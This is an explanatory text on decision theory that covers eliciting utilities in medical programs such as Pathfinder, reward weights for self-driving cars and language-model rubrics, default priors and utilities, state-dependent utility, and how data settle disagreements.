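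The estimate depends on who those workers are. People who know little about the danger or have no other job to go to accept less money, and poorer people usually accept less than richer ones. A government that applies the result to everybody must therefore decide whether to use an average or let the value rise with income.

People who refuse to choose a number still make the trade-off. Suppose strengthening a school would cost a town 500,000 dollars and reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a collapse that would kill 100 pupils. This would prevent 0.1 deaths on average, at 5 million dollars per death prevented. If the town refuses because of the cost, it acts as if preventing a pupil's death were worth less than 5 million dollars.

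### Pathfinder's table of diagnoses

The standard gamble is hard to use when a decision involves both trivial and fatal results. Few people can say whether two weeks of antibiotics are as bad as a one-in-a-million or a one-in-100,000 risk of death. The developers of Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, therefore combined gambles with questions about money.

*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes the program, which a team at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began in 1983. It covers more than 60 diseases. A pathologist enters what is visible under the microscope, and the program calculates the probability of each disease and suggests what to look for next. To choose these suggestions, it uses a table with a utility for every pairing of a patient's actual disease and the pathologist's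 diagnosis.

The team took these utilities from one person, Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who also supplied most of the medical knowledge. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) explains how they shortened the work for a version with 51 diseases. The full table had 51² = 2,601 entries. The expert first grouped diseases with the same treatment and the same prospects, such as the nine types of Hodgkin's disease, which left 26 groups and 676 entries.

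He then ranked the 26 cases in which the diagnosis is right and put a number on each. He changed the ranking considerably as he did so, and about halfway through he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" For each wrong diagnosis, he started from the most similar case he had already valued and adjusted the number. For example, if the pathologist diagnoses cat-scratch disease in a patient who has sinus hyperplasia, the only harm is several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, which the expert would pay 100 dollars to avoid.

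For serious outcomes, the team used a form of the standard gamble. The expert imagined, for instance, that he had Hodgkin's disease and that a pathologist had mistaken it for a harmless infection. He imagined a magic pill that would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him immediately and painlessly with probability p. The utility of the misdiagnosis is 1 − p at the value of p where he is indifferent between taking the pill and not taking it.

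To put the 100 dollars on the same scale, the team needed a price for small risks of death. They asked the expert what he would pay to avoid risks from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. His price per unit of risk was constant to within a factor of two, with a median of 20 million dollars for a whole life, or 20 dollars per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death). At that price, 100 dollars is equivalent to 5 micromorts, so taking the antibiotics has a utility of 0.999995.

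The team relied on a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which the price per unit of risk is constant only for small risks, typically below 1 in 1,000. Above some level of risk, no amount of money is enough, so the price of 20 million dollars doesn't mean that the expert would agree to die for that sum. But the questions to the expert concerned risks of 1 in 1,000 or more, so the figure is less certain than the exact utilities suggest. Heckerman gives 10 million instead. At that price the antibiotics are as bad as 10 micromorts, so minor harms count twice as much relative to serious ones as they do at 20 million.

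The expert's profession also affected his first answers. He wanted to distinguish diseases with identical treatments because this helps research, and experts tend to worry about embarrassment and lawsuits if they are wrong. The team asked him to ignore these concerns and imagine he was the patient.

The team could also use the utilities to evaluate the program. In a comparison on 24 cases, replacing a simple Bayesian calculation with a method based on a different theory of evidence left patients worse off by about 10,000 micromorts on average, which is a 1 in 100 risk of death. A difference in expert ratings would not have shown how much patients stood to lose. But the utilities didn't clearly improve the diagnoses. The program agreed with the best diagnosis, as calculated from the expert's own probabilities and utilities, in 17 of the 24 cases, whether it chose the most probable disease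 or the diagnosis with the highest expected utility. A test this small could easily have missed a real advantage.

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, used utilities to decide whether a more detailed version of the system was worth building. That version needed 74,854 probabilities, of which the expert assessed 13,736 by hand, and took about 40 hours longer to build than a simpler one. The expert rated its results about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the ratings didn't show whether the improvement justified the extra work. Heckerman and Nathwani compared the expected utilities for patients in 53 cases and concluded that the improvement was worth the work.

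### Starting from other people's utilities

A program that advises patients could ask each of them for a full set of utilities, but few would have the time to answer. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* tests a shorter method, again with data from the prenatal clinic. The women there were deciding whether to have a test for Down's syndrome. The tests can cause a miscarriage, and they differ in accuracy and in how early a woman can have them.

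The database contained complete utilities from 55 women for 22 outcomes. A healthy baby, with full knowledge throughout the pregnancy that it was healthy, counted as 1. The woman's own death counted as 0, on the assumption that it is equally bad for everyone. The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of women, calculate how much expected utility one would lose by following the plan that is best for the other.
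2. Group the women so that these losses are small within each group.
3. Choose one woman's utilities to represent each group.
4. Find a short series of questions that identifies the group of a new patient.

Women in the same group can have very different utilities, as long as the same plan is best for them. The model allowed 18 plans, but only four were best for anyone in the database. The questions are easier than in a full standard gamble. A patient says whether she prefers one outcome to another, or to a gamble with a stated probability, so she never has to find the probability herself. Teenagers needed at most six questions, and women of 45 needed at most five.

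The questions differ with age because the probabilities do. A teenager is very unlikely to have a child with Down's syndrome, so only an extreme view of that outcome would change the usual advice not to test. At 45 the probability is much higher, and attitudes to miscarriage and abortion matter more. The method also made larger errors for 45-year-olds, probably because small differences in utility can change which plan is best.

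Chajewska and Koller instead estimate how utilities vary across the whole population. Their program can then choose the questions most likely to affect the decision and detect when a patient's answers are unusual. It can also correct for noise by moving her answers towards those of similar women. This helps if she misunderstood a question or was tired, but if she sincerely holds a rare view, the program replaces part of it with other people's views. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking such patients more questions.

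Both methods assume that new patients resemble the women in the database, all of whom had come to one clinic for counselling. A patient from elsewhere might have views that none of them shared, but her answers to a few yes-or-no questions would still assign her to one of the groups.

### Reward weights written by designers

Engineers often set the weights themselves. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Reliable Message Delivery*, Chu and Halpern study a computer that has to send a message over an unreliable connection. They assign a penalty to each attempt to send it and to each unit of time spent waiting, then add these up. They admit that a simple sum may be unrealistic. For example, a person with a magazine may not mind waiting for 15 minutes but then become increasingly impatient.

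Chu and Halpern also explain why such costs are useful. Engineers traditionally reject any design that might do something unsafe. Chu and Halpern compare a design that is always safe but gets stuck 20% of the time with one that is unsafe 2% of the time and gets stuck 2% of the time. The traditional requirement rules out the second design without comparing the two. With costs, the second design is better if an unsafe result is less than nine times as bad as getting stuck, because it gets stuck 18 percentage points less often and is unsafe 2 points more often.

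Weights that look reasonable one by one can imply an absurd exchange rate. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tests for this in self-driving cars by comparing three trips. In one the car arrives, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it never moves. A sensible reward function puts arriving first and crashing last. If G is the total reward for a trip, there is then a probability p at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

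p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes) = G(parked)

This is a standard gamble in reverse. Instead of asking a person for p, the test calculates it from the rewards. It then converts p into the distance driven per crash:

kilometres per crash = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a successful trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. In one example, the trip is 1 kilometre long and p is 25%, so the car makes one successful trip for every three crashes. The result is 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 kilometres per crash. A car that maximised this reward would drive rather than stay parked even if it crashed about once every kilometre.

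In a simple case, designers can read the exchange rate from the weights. Suppose the car earns 1 point for each kilometre and loses C points in a crash, and staying parked earns nothing. Driving breaks even when the car averages C kilometres between crashes, whatever the length of the trips. With a penalty of 100, driving scores as well as staying parked even at one crash every 100 kilometres. A designer who would accept at most one crash in a million kilometres has to set the penalty at a million.

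A designer may still have a practical reason to choose a smaller penalty. A program crashes often when it starts learning, and with such a large penalty it may learn only to stay parked. The smaller penalty may then be useful for training, but it doesn't express how bad the designer thinks a crash is. Chu and Halpern mention researchers who went further in this direction by looking for a utility function that would make messages avoid busy parts of a computer network, so they judged the function by the behaviour it produced.

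Developers of language models also write weights by hand when they train a model with a rubric instead of a reward model learned from comparisons. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, with points for each. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria serve as the reward.

Suppose the rubric for a question about severe chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points each for using plain language, listing possible causes and asking about other symptoms. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 6 points, and one that only says to call an ambulance earns 5, so training would favour the more dangerous answer. Raising the 5 points to 7 solves the problem until someone adds another criterion worth 2 points. Adding up points is the wrong method for this question, because a list of causes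 is worth little to someone who doesn't know they need an ambulance. A better rule would give no points to an answer that doesn't advise calling one.

### Sensitivity analysis

All these methods give rough utilities, so it is worth checking which utilities affect the decision. Sensitivity analysis does this by changing them and seeing whether the best option changes too.

For the patient with the painful hip, let u be the utility of walking with pain. The operation has an expected utility of 0.836 + 0.12u, which exceeds u when u is below 0.95. The patient's answer of 0.9, the 0.85 from the time trade-off and the 0.94 from the inconsistent answer are all below 0.95. If u is 0.9, the utility of needing help to walk doesn't affect the choice, because even if it were 0, as bad as death, the operation would still be ahead by 0.908 to 0.9. An interviewer with little time should therefore ask more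 about living with pain.

Ha and Haddawy use the same idea to reduce the number of questions. Their program starts without the weights and discards every plan that is worse than another on all attributes, which is safe if the additive form holds. It then asks the user about the trade-off likely to eliminate most of the remaining plans, and stops when the user is satisfied with those left.

For example, suppose the traveller can choose between these holidays:

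| | Diving score | Journey score |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Y** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Z** | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Y is better than Z whatever the weights. X is better than Y if the weight of diving is above 0.6, so the program only has to determine whether that weight is above or below 0.6.

When Heckerman and colleagues replaced Pathfinder's utilities for one patient with those suitable for another, the diagnosis it recommended could change significantly. Its suggestions about what to look for next were much more stable. In an informal study, they were often similar even with a crude table that gave 1 for confusing two benign or two malignant diseases and 0 for confusing a benign disease with a malignant one. The team therefore let the program suggest observations but not diagnoses.

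### Whose values the system uses

Heckerman and colleagues think that a pathologist only provides information and that the utilities should be the patient's. They describe a patient with a 90% probability of mononucleosis, a benign infection, and a 10% probability of Hodgkin's disease. Immediate treatment of Hodgkin's disease improves the chance of survival, but the treatment is painful, debilitating, and useless against mononucleosis. By the threshold formula, the patient should start now if delaying a necessary treatment is more than nine times as bad as having an unnecessary one, and two patients can reasonably disagree about whether it is.

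Pathfinder withheld the diagnosis, so the patient and the doctors had to make this judgement themselves. A doctor who doesn't ask the patient will have to guess. Heckerman and colleagues hoped that doctors would eventually report probabilities to one another and work out the best treatment together with the patient.

This solution doesn't work for a system that acts by itself, such as a self-driving car, which can't give a pedestrian the probabilities and wait for an answer. The car's passengers benefit from a faster trip, while people outside it bear part of the risk, so the two groups may want different penalties for a crash. The company that sells the car also has its own interests. Asking everyone would produce many tables of utilities, and the designers would again need a common scale to combine them. They can at least publish the weights they choose, so pedestrians can work out how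 many kilometres per crash the car is set to accept and object if that number is too low.

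## How far utilities resemble initial probabilities

Bayes's theorem turns earlier probabilities into later ones, but it can't produce the first ones, just as the expected utility rule can't produce the utilities it averages. Probabilities must add up to 1 and utilities must fit a person's choices between gambles, but many different numbers meet these requirements.

So far, Porta Mana and Mæland's comparison in *Utilities* is correct. Whether the resemblance extends further depends on how people choose utilities and initial probabilities when they know little, and on how well evidence can correct a bad choice.

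### Default priors

The oldest rule for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives cases equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. For the factory's two kinds of component, that means 50% each. But the result depends on how we divide the cases. Suppose a component lasts at most 12 years and counts as short-lived if it fails in its first year. If we treat the 12 possible years of failure as equally probable, the probability of a short life is 1/12. This is below the factory's threshold of 1/11, so the best label changes from 1 to 0.

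Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose we know only that a component lasts between 1 and 4 years. If all lifetimes are equally probable, it has a 1/3 probability of lasting less than 2 years. We could also describe it by its failure rate, which is 1 divided by the lifetime and lies between 0.25 and 1 per year. If all rates are equally probable, the probability that it lasts less than 2 years is 2/3.

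The physicist Edwin Jaynes advocated a more general rule, maximum entropy. Among all the probabilities that agree with what we know, we choose those with the highest entropy, which leave the outcome as unpredictable as our knowledge allows. Suppose refunds can only be 100, 200 or 600, and the factory knows that they average 200. Many sets of probabilities fit that average, including a 100% chance of 200. Maximum entropy gives about 50%, 38% and 12%. If the average were unknown, it would give 1/3 each, as indifference does.

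Maximum entropy also depends on how we divide the cases, though less so when we know more. If we split refunds of 600 into two cases because they have two different causes, their total probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when we don't know the average, but only from 12.5% to 13.1% when we do.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, found a rule for choosing a prior that gives equivalent results on any scale. The prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the unknown quantity. For the share s of short-lived components, the density is proportional to 1/√[s(1 − s)]. Applying the rule to the odds s/(1 − s) gives an equivalent prior.

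But Jeffreys' prior depends on how we collect the data. Say an inspector has examined ten components, and only the tenth was short-lived. If the inspector had planned to examine exactly ten, the next component has a 13.6% probability of being short-lived. If the inspector had planned to continue until the first short-lived component, the probability is 9.5%.

### Default utilities

For utilities, the counterpart of indifference is to count every error as equally bad. The result also depends on how the cases are divided. Suppose a component has a 40% probability of being long-lived, a 30% probability of being short-lived because of bad solder, and a 30% probability of being short-lived because of a faulty chip. With three labels, the best one is "long-lived", because it is the most likely to be right. If we merge the two kinds of short-lived component, the best label is "short-lived", which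 has a 60% chance of being right.

Squared error is the usual default for numerical estimates, and *Utilities* calls it "extremely abused". Its example is an operator who must supply between 100 and 200 megawatts without knowing the demand. Supplying too little may be worse than supplying too much, so the chapter suggests doubling the squared error for shortfalls. If every demand in the range is equally likely, this raises the best supply from 150 megawatts to about 159.

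Squared error also gives different answers on different scales. If a component is equally likely to last 1 year or 4 years, the best estimate of its lifetime is 2.5 years. The best estimate of its failure rate is 0.625 per year, which corresponds to a lifetime of 1.6 years.

The statistician Christian Robert proposed "intrinsic losses" to solve this problem, much as Jeffreys did for priors. An intrinsic loss measures how much the distribution of the data under the estimate differs from the distribution under the true value, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that components fail at a constant but unknown rate, and that their average lifetime is equally likely to be 1 year or 4 years. The average divergence of the estimated distribution from the true one is lowest when the estimated lifetime is 2.5 years, whether we work with lifetimes or rates.

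We still have to choose the order of the two distributions, because the divergence isn't symmetric. If we swap them, the best estimate is 1.6 years. An intrinsic loss also doesn't depend on what the estimate is for. A factory that pays a heavy penalty for overstating a lifetime needs a lower estimate than one that doesn't, even if both have the same data.

Abbas (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, applies Jaynes's rule to utilities. If results are ranked from worst to best, with utilities running from 0 to 1, the increases from each result to the next are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. For a continuous quantity such as money, the slope of the utility function plays the role of a probability density, and Abbas calls it a utility density. When we know only part of someone's preferences, we choose the utility density with the highest entropy that fits what we know.

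If we know only the order of the factory's four results, the three increases are equal and the utilities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An error on a long-lived component then lowers utility by 1/3 and an error on a short-lived one lowers it by 1, so the threshold is 25%. If we instead apply the rule to all amounts of money between −335 and 165, utility rises linearly with money and the threshold is 1/11 (about 9%), as in the factory's own table. At a probability of 20%, the two descriptions lead to different labels.

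High entropy is a natural way to express ignorance in a probability distribution, but not in a utility function. A utility function that rises in a straight line describes a person who values every extra dollar equally, and not knowing someone's attitude to money is no reason to believe they have this one. The rule may still be a practical way to fill gaps between a few elicited utilities, if someone later checks the result.

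### Deriving a utility for money

Jaynes thought utilities had a weaker formal basis than priors. According to van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2015), in *An Outline of the Bayesian Decision Theory*, he knew of no formal principles for assigning numbers to losses, even in purely economic problems, and concluded that decision theory couldn't be fundamental.

Unlike Jaynes, Abraham Wald worried more about priors than about utilities. Spanos (2016), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, quotes a 1939 article in which Wald wrote that we generally cannot determine a prior, so any assumption about it is hypothetical. He introduced priors because they helped him prove theorems and calculate the best procedure. He also said that the best procedure depends only on the weights we give to errors, and he took those weights as given. Someone designing an inspection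 for a factory with known costs may well agree with Wald, while a physicist estimating a constant of nature with no particular use in mind has more reason to agree with Jaynes.

Van Erp and colleagues try to answer Jaynes by deriving a utility for money from two requirements. They write f(x, z) for the perceived change when a person's wealth goes from z to x.

1. The change must not depend on the unit of money, so f(x, z) = f(cx, cz) for any positive c. Going from ten dollars to one must feel the same if we count in cents.
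2. Going directly from z to x must feel the same as going there through an intermediate amount y.

By the first requirement, f depends only on the ratio x/z. By the second, we can choose a scale on which the changes for successive steps add up. If f is also smooth, gives 0 for no change and is negative for a loss, it must be

f(x, z) = q × log(x/z)

where q is a positive constant that psychologists would have to measure. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed this logarithmic utility in 1738. If a person has 100 dollars, losing 50 is then exactly as bad as gaining 100 is good.

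The first requirement is the weak point because it assumes that no amount of money has special importance, which is a claim about what people value. A person's feelings shouldn't change when we count the same money in cents, but the equation also implies that falling from 1,000 dollars to 100 is exactly as bad as falling from 10 dollars to 1. Someone who must pay 500 dollars in rent can reasonably disagree. Their utility could depend on wealth divided by rent, a ratio that is the same in dollars and cents.

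The derivation also allows a second solution, the power law (x/z)^q. Van Erp and colleagues consider it equivalent in content to the logarithm because the two differ only in the scale of utility. Both rank amounts of money the same way, but they can rank gambles differently by expected utility. Suppose a person with 100 dollars can accept an even chance of ending up with 25 or 256. With q = 1/2, the average utility of the gamble under the power law is (0.5 + 1.6)/2 = 1.05, compared with 1 for refusing, so the person should accept. Under the logarithm, the average is about −0.22q, compared with 0 for refusing, so the person should refuse. In the logarithmic form, q only sets the unit of utility, whereas in the power law it also determines how much risk is acceptable.

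Van Erp and colleagues doubt that a person should always maximise expected utility, and propose averaging it with a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate. They admit that they haven't derived this rule from consistency, so the choice of rule remains open. Even if their whole argument succeeded, it would cover only money, and the factory would still have to decide how many dollars a customer's trouble is worth.

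### The product of prior, likelihood and loss

Priors and utilities also have a closer connection. Label 1 is the better choice for a component when

(prior odds of a short life) × (likelihood ratio) × (cost ratio) > 1

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result for a short-lived component divided by its probability for a long-lived one. The cost ratio is how many times worse an error on a short-lived component is than an error on a long-lived one. When half of all components are short-lived, the prior odds are 1, so the product of the prior odds, likelihood ratio and cost ratio after a pass is 1 × 1/4 × 10 = 2.5. Doubling the prior odds and halving the cost ratio would leave this product unchanged.

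In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) recall Herman Rubin's "unfortunately ignored" 1987 remark that Bayesian decisions depend on the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product. We can therefore multiply each state's prior probability by any positive number and divide the utilities in that state by the same number without changing any choice, as long as the new priors add up to 1.

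For example, two managers can have very different beliefs and utilities but always agree on the label:

| | Manager 1 | Manager 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of a long life** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Probability of a short life** | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| **Label 0: utility if long-lived, if short-lived** | 15, −335 | 30, −223.3 |
| **Label 1: utility if long-lived, if short-lived** | −35, 165 | −70, 110 |
| **Expected utility of label 0** | −160 | −160 |
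| **Expected utility of label 1** | 65 | 65 |

Manager 2's utilities are twice manager 1's if the component is long-lived and two thirds of manager 1's if it is short-lived. After the component passes the test, manager 1 puts the probability of a short life at 20% and manager 2 puts it at 43%, but both still choose label 1. No test result can lead them to choose different labels as long as they agree on how often the test is wrong.

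Robert and Rousseau conclude that statisticians should check how sensitive a decision is to the loss as well as to the prior. Earlier work on robust Bayesian methods had mostly examined the prior. They add that the loss is hard to separate from the statistical model, because many estimated quantities exist only within a model. For example, a component has a single failure rate only if its risk of failing is the same every year, so a loss for errors in that rate depends on this assumption.

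Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that an agent can even respond to evidence without a separate prior. It needs only the products of probability and utility, and ignores the cases that the evidence rules out. For a component that passes the test, manager 1's products for label 0 are 0.4 × 15 = 6 if it is long-lived and 0.1 × (−335) = −33.5 if it is short-lived, for a total of −27.5. For label 1 they are −14 and 16.5, for a total of 2.5. The manager can compare these totals and choose label 1 without calculating a new probability. The agent therefore needs fewer separate inputs, but it still has to get the products from somewhere.

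### State-dependent utility

Manager 2's utilities look odd because they seem to double the value of money when a component is long-lived. Economists call a utility state-dependent if the value of the same prize depends on what is true. Such utilities are sometimes reasonable, as when money is worth more to a person who needs medical treatment.

If we allow utilities to depend on the state of the world, we can't read an agent's beliefs from its choices. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could assign the same prior to every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently the agents behave, and explain the differences by their utilities. We can't even tell which events an agent considers impossible. A factory owner who takes no precautions against fire may believe that a fire can't happen, or may not care what happens if there is one.

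Baccelli also describes a less familiar case in which both the probabilities and the utilities depend on the option. An agent could have manager 1's beliefs and utilities when considering label 1, and manager 2's when considering label 0. This agent would make the same choices as manager 1 but believe that the label affects how long a component lasts.

In an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, a trader may receive prizes in a foreign coin worth either 1 or 3 dollars, and both explanations of the trader's choices are natural. If dollars have a constant value, the choices fit a 50% probability that the coin is worth 3 dollars. If coins have a constant value, they fit 75%. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only after we have decided which prizes keep their value in every state. Here, knowing that the trader cares only about dollars would be enough to settle on 50%.

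Schervish and colleagues also prove that we can do without a prize of constant value if the agent can compare outcomes of an imagined experiment, with known probabilities, that determines both the prize and the state of the world. The trader might compare having 300 coins in a world with the low rate to having 100 coins in a world with the high rate. A trader who cares only about dollars finds these equally good. The trader is already known to be indifferent between receiving 300 coins only if the rate is low and receiving 100 coins only if it is high. Since the two prizes are equally good, the two rates must be equally probable.

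But nobody can offer the trader a choice of exchange rates, so we have to trust the trader's answer to a hypothetical question. Wakker and Zank list other ways to identify the probabilities, such as letting the agent influence which state occurs or assuming that some prizes have the same value in every state. They note that most researchers have had to add information beyond the agent's observed choices.

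The unit of payment can change which option is better, even when the probabilities are fixed. *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2011) examines this issue for statistical decisions. Suppose two states are equally probable. Option A loses 100 only in state 1, and option B loses 150 only in state 2. If the losses are in dollars, A is better, with an expected loss of 50 against 75. If they are in coins worth 3 dollars in state 1 and 1 dollar in state 2, A's expected loss is 150 dollars and B's is still 75, so B is better. A designer who copies a table of losses therefore has to know what its units are worth in each state.

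Baccelli thinks choices leave an agent's beliefs unidentified but essentially reveal its desires, because rescaling the utilities within each state never changes which prizes the agent prefers in that state or how willing it is to take risks with them.

This is of limited use to the factory because its threshold depends on comparing errors in different states, and rescaling changes that comparison. The cost ratio is 10 for manager 1 and 3.3 for manager 2. We can learn nothing about the managers' desires except that both prefer the right label in either state. If a program stores its probabilities and utilities separately, we can read both directly, so this difficulty mainly concerns people and systems that we know only by their choices.

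### How data correct a prior

So far priors and utilities have looked interchangeable, but they differ in what happens as data accumulate. Suppose two designers want to estimate the share of short-lived components, and each starts with a Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the designer had already seen a short-lived components and b long-lived ones. After n more components, of which k are short-lived, the probability that the next one is short-lived is

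(a + k) / (a + b + n)

| Prior | No data | 1 short-lived in 10 | 200 short-lived in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beta(1, 1)** | 50% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| **Beta(1, 19)** | 5% | 6.7% | 19.7% |

After examining ten components, the designers have probabilities on opposite sides of the factory's 9.1% threshold, so they choose different labels for a component they haven't examined. After a thousand, their probabilities are nearly the same and they choose the same label.

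The designers could still choose different labels if the share of short-lived components were very close to the threshold. With 91 in 1,000, their probabilities are 9.18% and 9.02%. But then the choice hardly matters, because each designer estimates that the two labels differ by at most about 0.5 per component. After seeing 1 short-lived component in 10, the designer with the higher probability estimates that label 0 would be worse by about 42.

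This convergence requires, among other things, that neither designer rule out the truth in advance. Someone who is certain that at most 5% of components are short-lived will never predict more than 5%, even if every component fails. *The Dirichlet-mixture belief distribution* (2024), a chapter of the course notes, avoids this with a prior that doesn't treat any frequency as impossible. The prior's settings also reflect roughly how much data it should take to overcome the initial beliefs, by default ranging from one observation to about a million.

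The amount of data matters because a strong prior can keep an estimate near its starting value even after all the data one could realistically collect. A designer with a Beta(1,000, 19,000) prior also starts at 5%, but reaches only 5.7% after observing 1,000 components, 200 of them short-lived. If 20% of components are short-lived, this designer needs to observe about 7,500 components before the estimate crosses the threshold.

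The designers must also agree on how the data relate to what they want to know. Suppose they can't observe lifetimes and know only that 32% of components fail the test. One believes the test fails 80% of short-lived components and 20% of long-lived ones, which implies that 20% of components are short-lived. The other believes the figures are 90% and 30%, which implies that 3.3% are short-lived. More tests of the same kind will make the 32% more precise, but the designers will still choose different labels. To settle the disagreement, they need test results for some components whose lifetimes they know. Similarly, old data may not help if the production process keeps changing.

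Mathematicians have proved general versions of this convergence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that two agents can expect their predictions to become arbitrarily close if they agree about which events have probability zero. Joseph Doob had earlier shown that, under broad conditions, an agent will find the true value except in a set of cases to which its prior assigns probability zero. This guarantee is limited because the agent's own prior determines which cases can be neglected. David Freedman and Persi Diaconis later found that, in problems with infinitely many unknown quantities, some priors that look reasonable lead to a wrong answer however much data the agent collects.

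### How data affect a disagreement about utilities

Suppose that both designers use the same prior but different utilities. One uses the factory's threshold of 1/11, and the other considers both errors equally bad and so uses a threshold of 1/2. After seeing 200 short-lived components in 1,000, both put the probability that the next one is short-lived at about 20%. The designer with the threshold of 1/11 gives it label 1, and the other gives it label 0. Seeing a million more components with the same share of short-lived ones would not resolve this disagreement.

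Data can even create the disagreement. With the Beta(1, 19) prior, both designers start with a 5% probability that a component is short-lived, and both choose label 0. They disagree only once the data raise that probability above 1/11. If 2% or 60% of components turned out to be short-lived, they would agree on the label despite their different utilities.

The disagreement persists because learning the share of short-lived components still leaves the designers uncertain about each one. Information about each component can reduce the disagreement. Suppose half of all components are short-lived, and the factory can repeat its test with independent errors. With one test per component, the designers disagree on 50% of components. With three tests they disagree on 24%, and with nine they disagree on about 4%. If they knew every lifetime exactly, they would always choose the same label, because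 both prefer the right label to the wrong one.

As we would expect from Rubin's remark, the cost ratio behaves like a prior for the individual component, in that evidence about the component can overcome either. But evidence can't overcome a disagreement about which result is better in a known state. For example, a competitor who wants the factory to fail would choose the wrong label for every component whose lifetime was certain.

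### Evidence about preferences

Designers can also collect evidence about utilities. Two designers may start with different guesses about how much a patient values walking with pain, then ask the patient about several gambles. If they agree on how the answers relate to utilities, their estimates can converge, just as estimates of a share can.

Designers who disagree about which decision rule the patient follows have the same problem as the designers with different beliefs about the test. If the patient's answer to the standard gamble is always 90%, a designer who assumes expected utility will infer a utility of 0.9, and one who assumes Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² will infer 0.81. Repeating the question won't settle which is right, though comparing answers to different kinds of gamble might.

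A survey of a million sighted and a million blind people could show almost exactly how each group values a year of blindness, but a health service would still have to decide which value to use. Two officials could disagree about that while agreeing on every fact in the survey. Evidence about a share of components narrows the disagreement between people with different priors, because their priors are guesses about that share. Evidence about preferences likewise narrows disagreement about what people want, but the officials also disagree about whose preferences should count.

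The contrast between utilities and initial probabilities is weaker for the most basic assumptions behind a prior, because a designer has to take for granted that future components will resemble past ones. Even so, designers can find out which of two predictions was closer by observing later components, but the designers with thresholds of 1/11 and 1/2 can see every lifetime and each still think the other chose badly.

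However, data can correct the predictions inside a derived utility, such as the failure rate used to calculate the factory's utility of −335. Designers who separate these predictions from the values they assign to final outcomes can use data to settle more of their disagreements.

### Why beliefs may not follow wishes

Wishful thinking can do harm even though only the products of probability and utility matter for the choice. A system that chose its beliefs by how pleasant they are would believe that every component is short-lived, use label 1, and expect to gain 165 per component. If only 5% of components were short-lived, it would lose an average of 25 per component.

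Caution can distort beliefs in a similar way. An engineer who worries about broken devices might raise a 5% probability of a short life to 20% to be safe. But errors on short-lived components are already ten times as bad in the factory's table, so the engineer counts the same worry twice. At 20% the factory chooses label 1, which is worse than label 0 by 22.5 per component if the true probability is 5%.

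The engineer could avoid counting it twice by treating both errors as equally bad and multiplying the odds of a short life by ten. This turns 5% into 34%, which is below 1/2, so the factory correctly chooses label 0. Changing the class proportions in the training data works the same way. But a manager who took the 34% for a real probability would prepare for almost seven times as many short-lived components as they should expect, and the engineer would have to calculate a new false probability if the cost of refunds changed.

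The distinction is easy to miss in methods that update on losses. In generalised Bayesian updating, a statistician starts with weights for several candidates and multiplies each by exp(−η × total loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate. Suppose two prediction programs start with equal weights, and the first program's total loss is 3 lower than the second's. With η = 1, the first program's weight becomes about 20 times as large as the second's, but with η = 0.1 it becomes only about 1.35 times as large.

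McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian*, prove that this is ordinary Bayesian updating only if η times the loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability each candidate gave to the data, plus a term that is the same for all candidates. With such a loss and η = 1, a difference of 3 means the first program gave the data a probability about 20 times as high. With any other loss, such as the cost of refunds, the weights describe how much to rely on each program, not how likely it is to be right. McAlinn and Takanashi call these weights a "decision posterior", in contrast to a "belief posterior". Someone also has to choose η, because a probability model no longer determines it.

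How much a person wants an outcome shouldn't change the probabilities he uses to make a decision, even when believing in the outcome makes it more likely. The philosopher William James described a mountaineer who must leap over a gap and is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. Suppose he has a 60% chance of success if he is confident and 40% if he isn't. He then has a good reason to build up his confidence, if he can, but these probabilities stay the same however much he wants to reach the other side. If he could also walk around the gap, he should use them to decide whether to jump at all.
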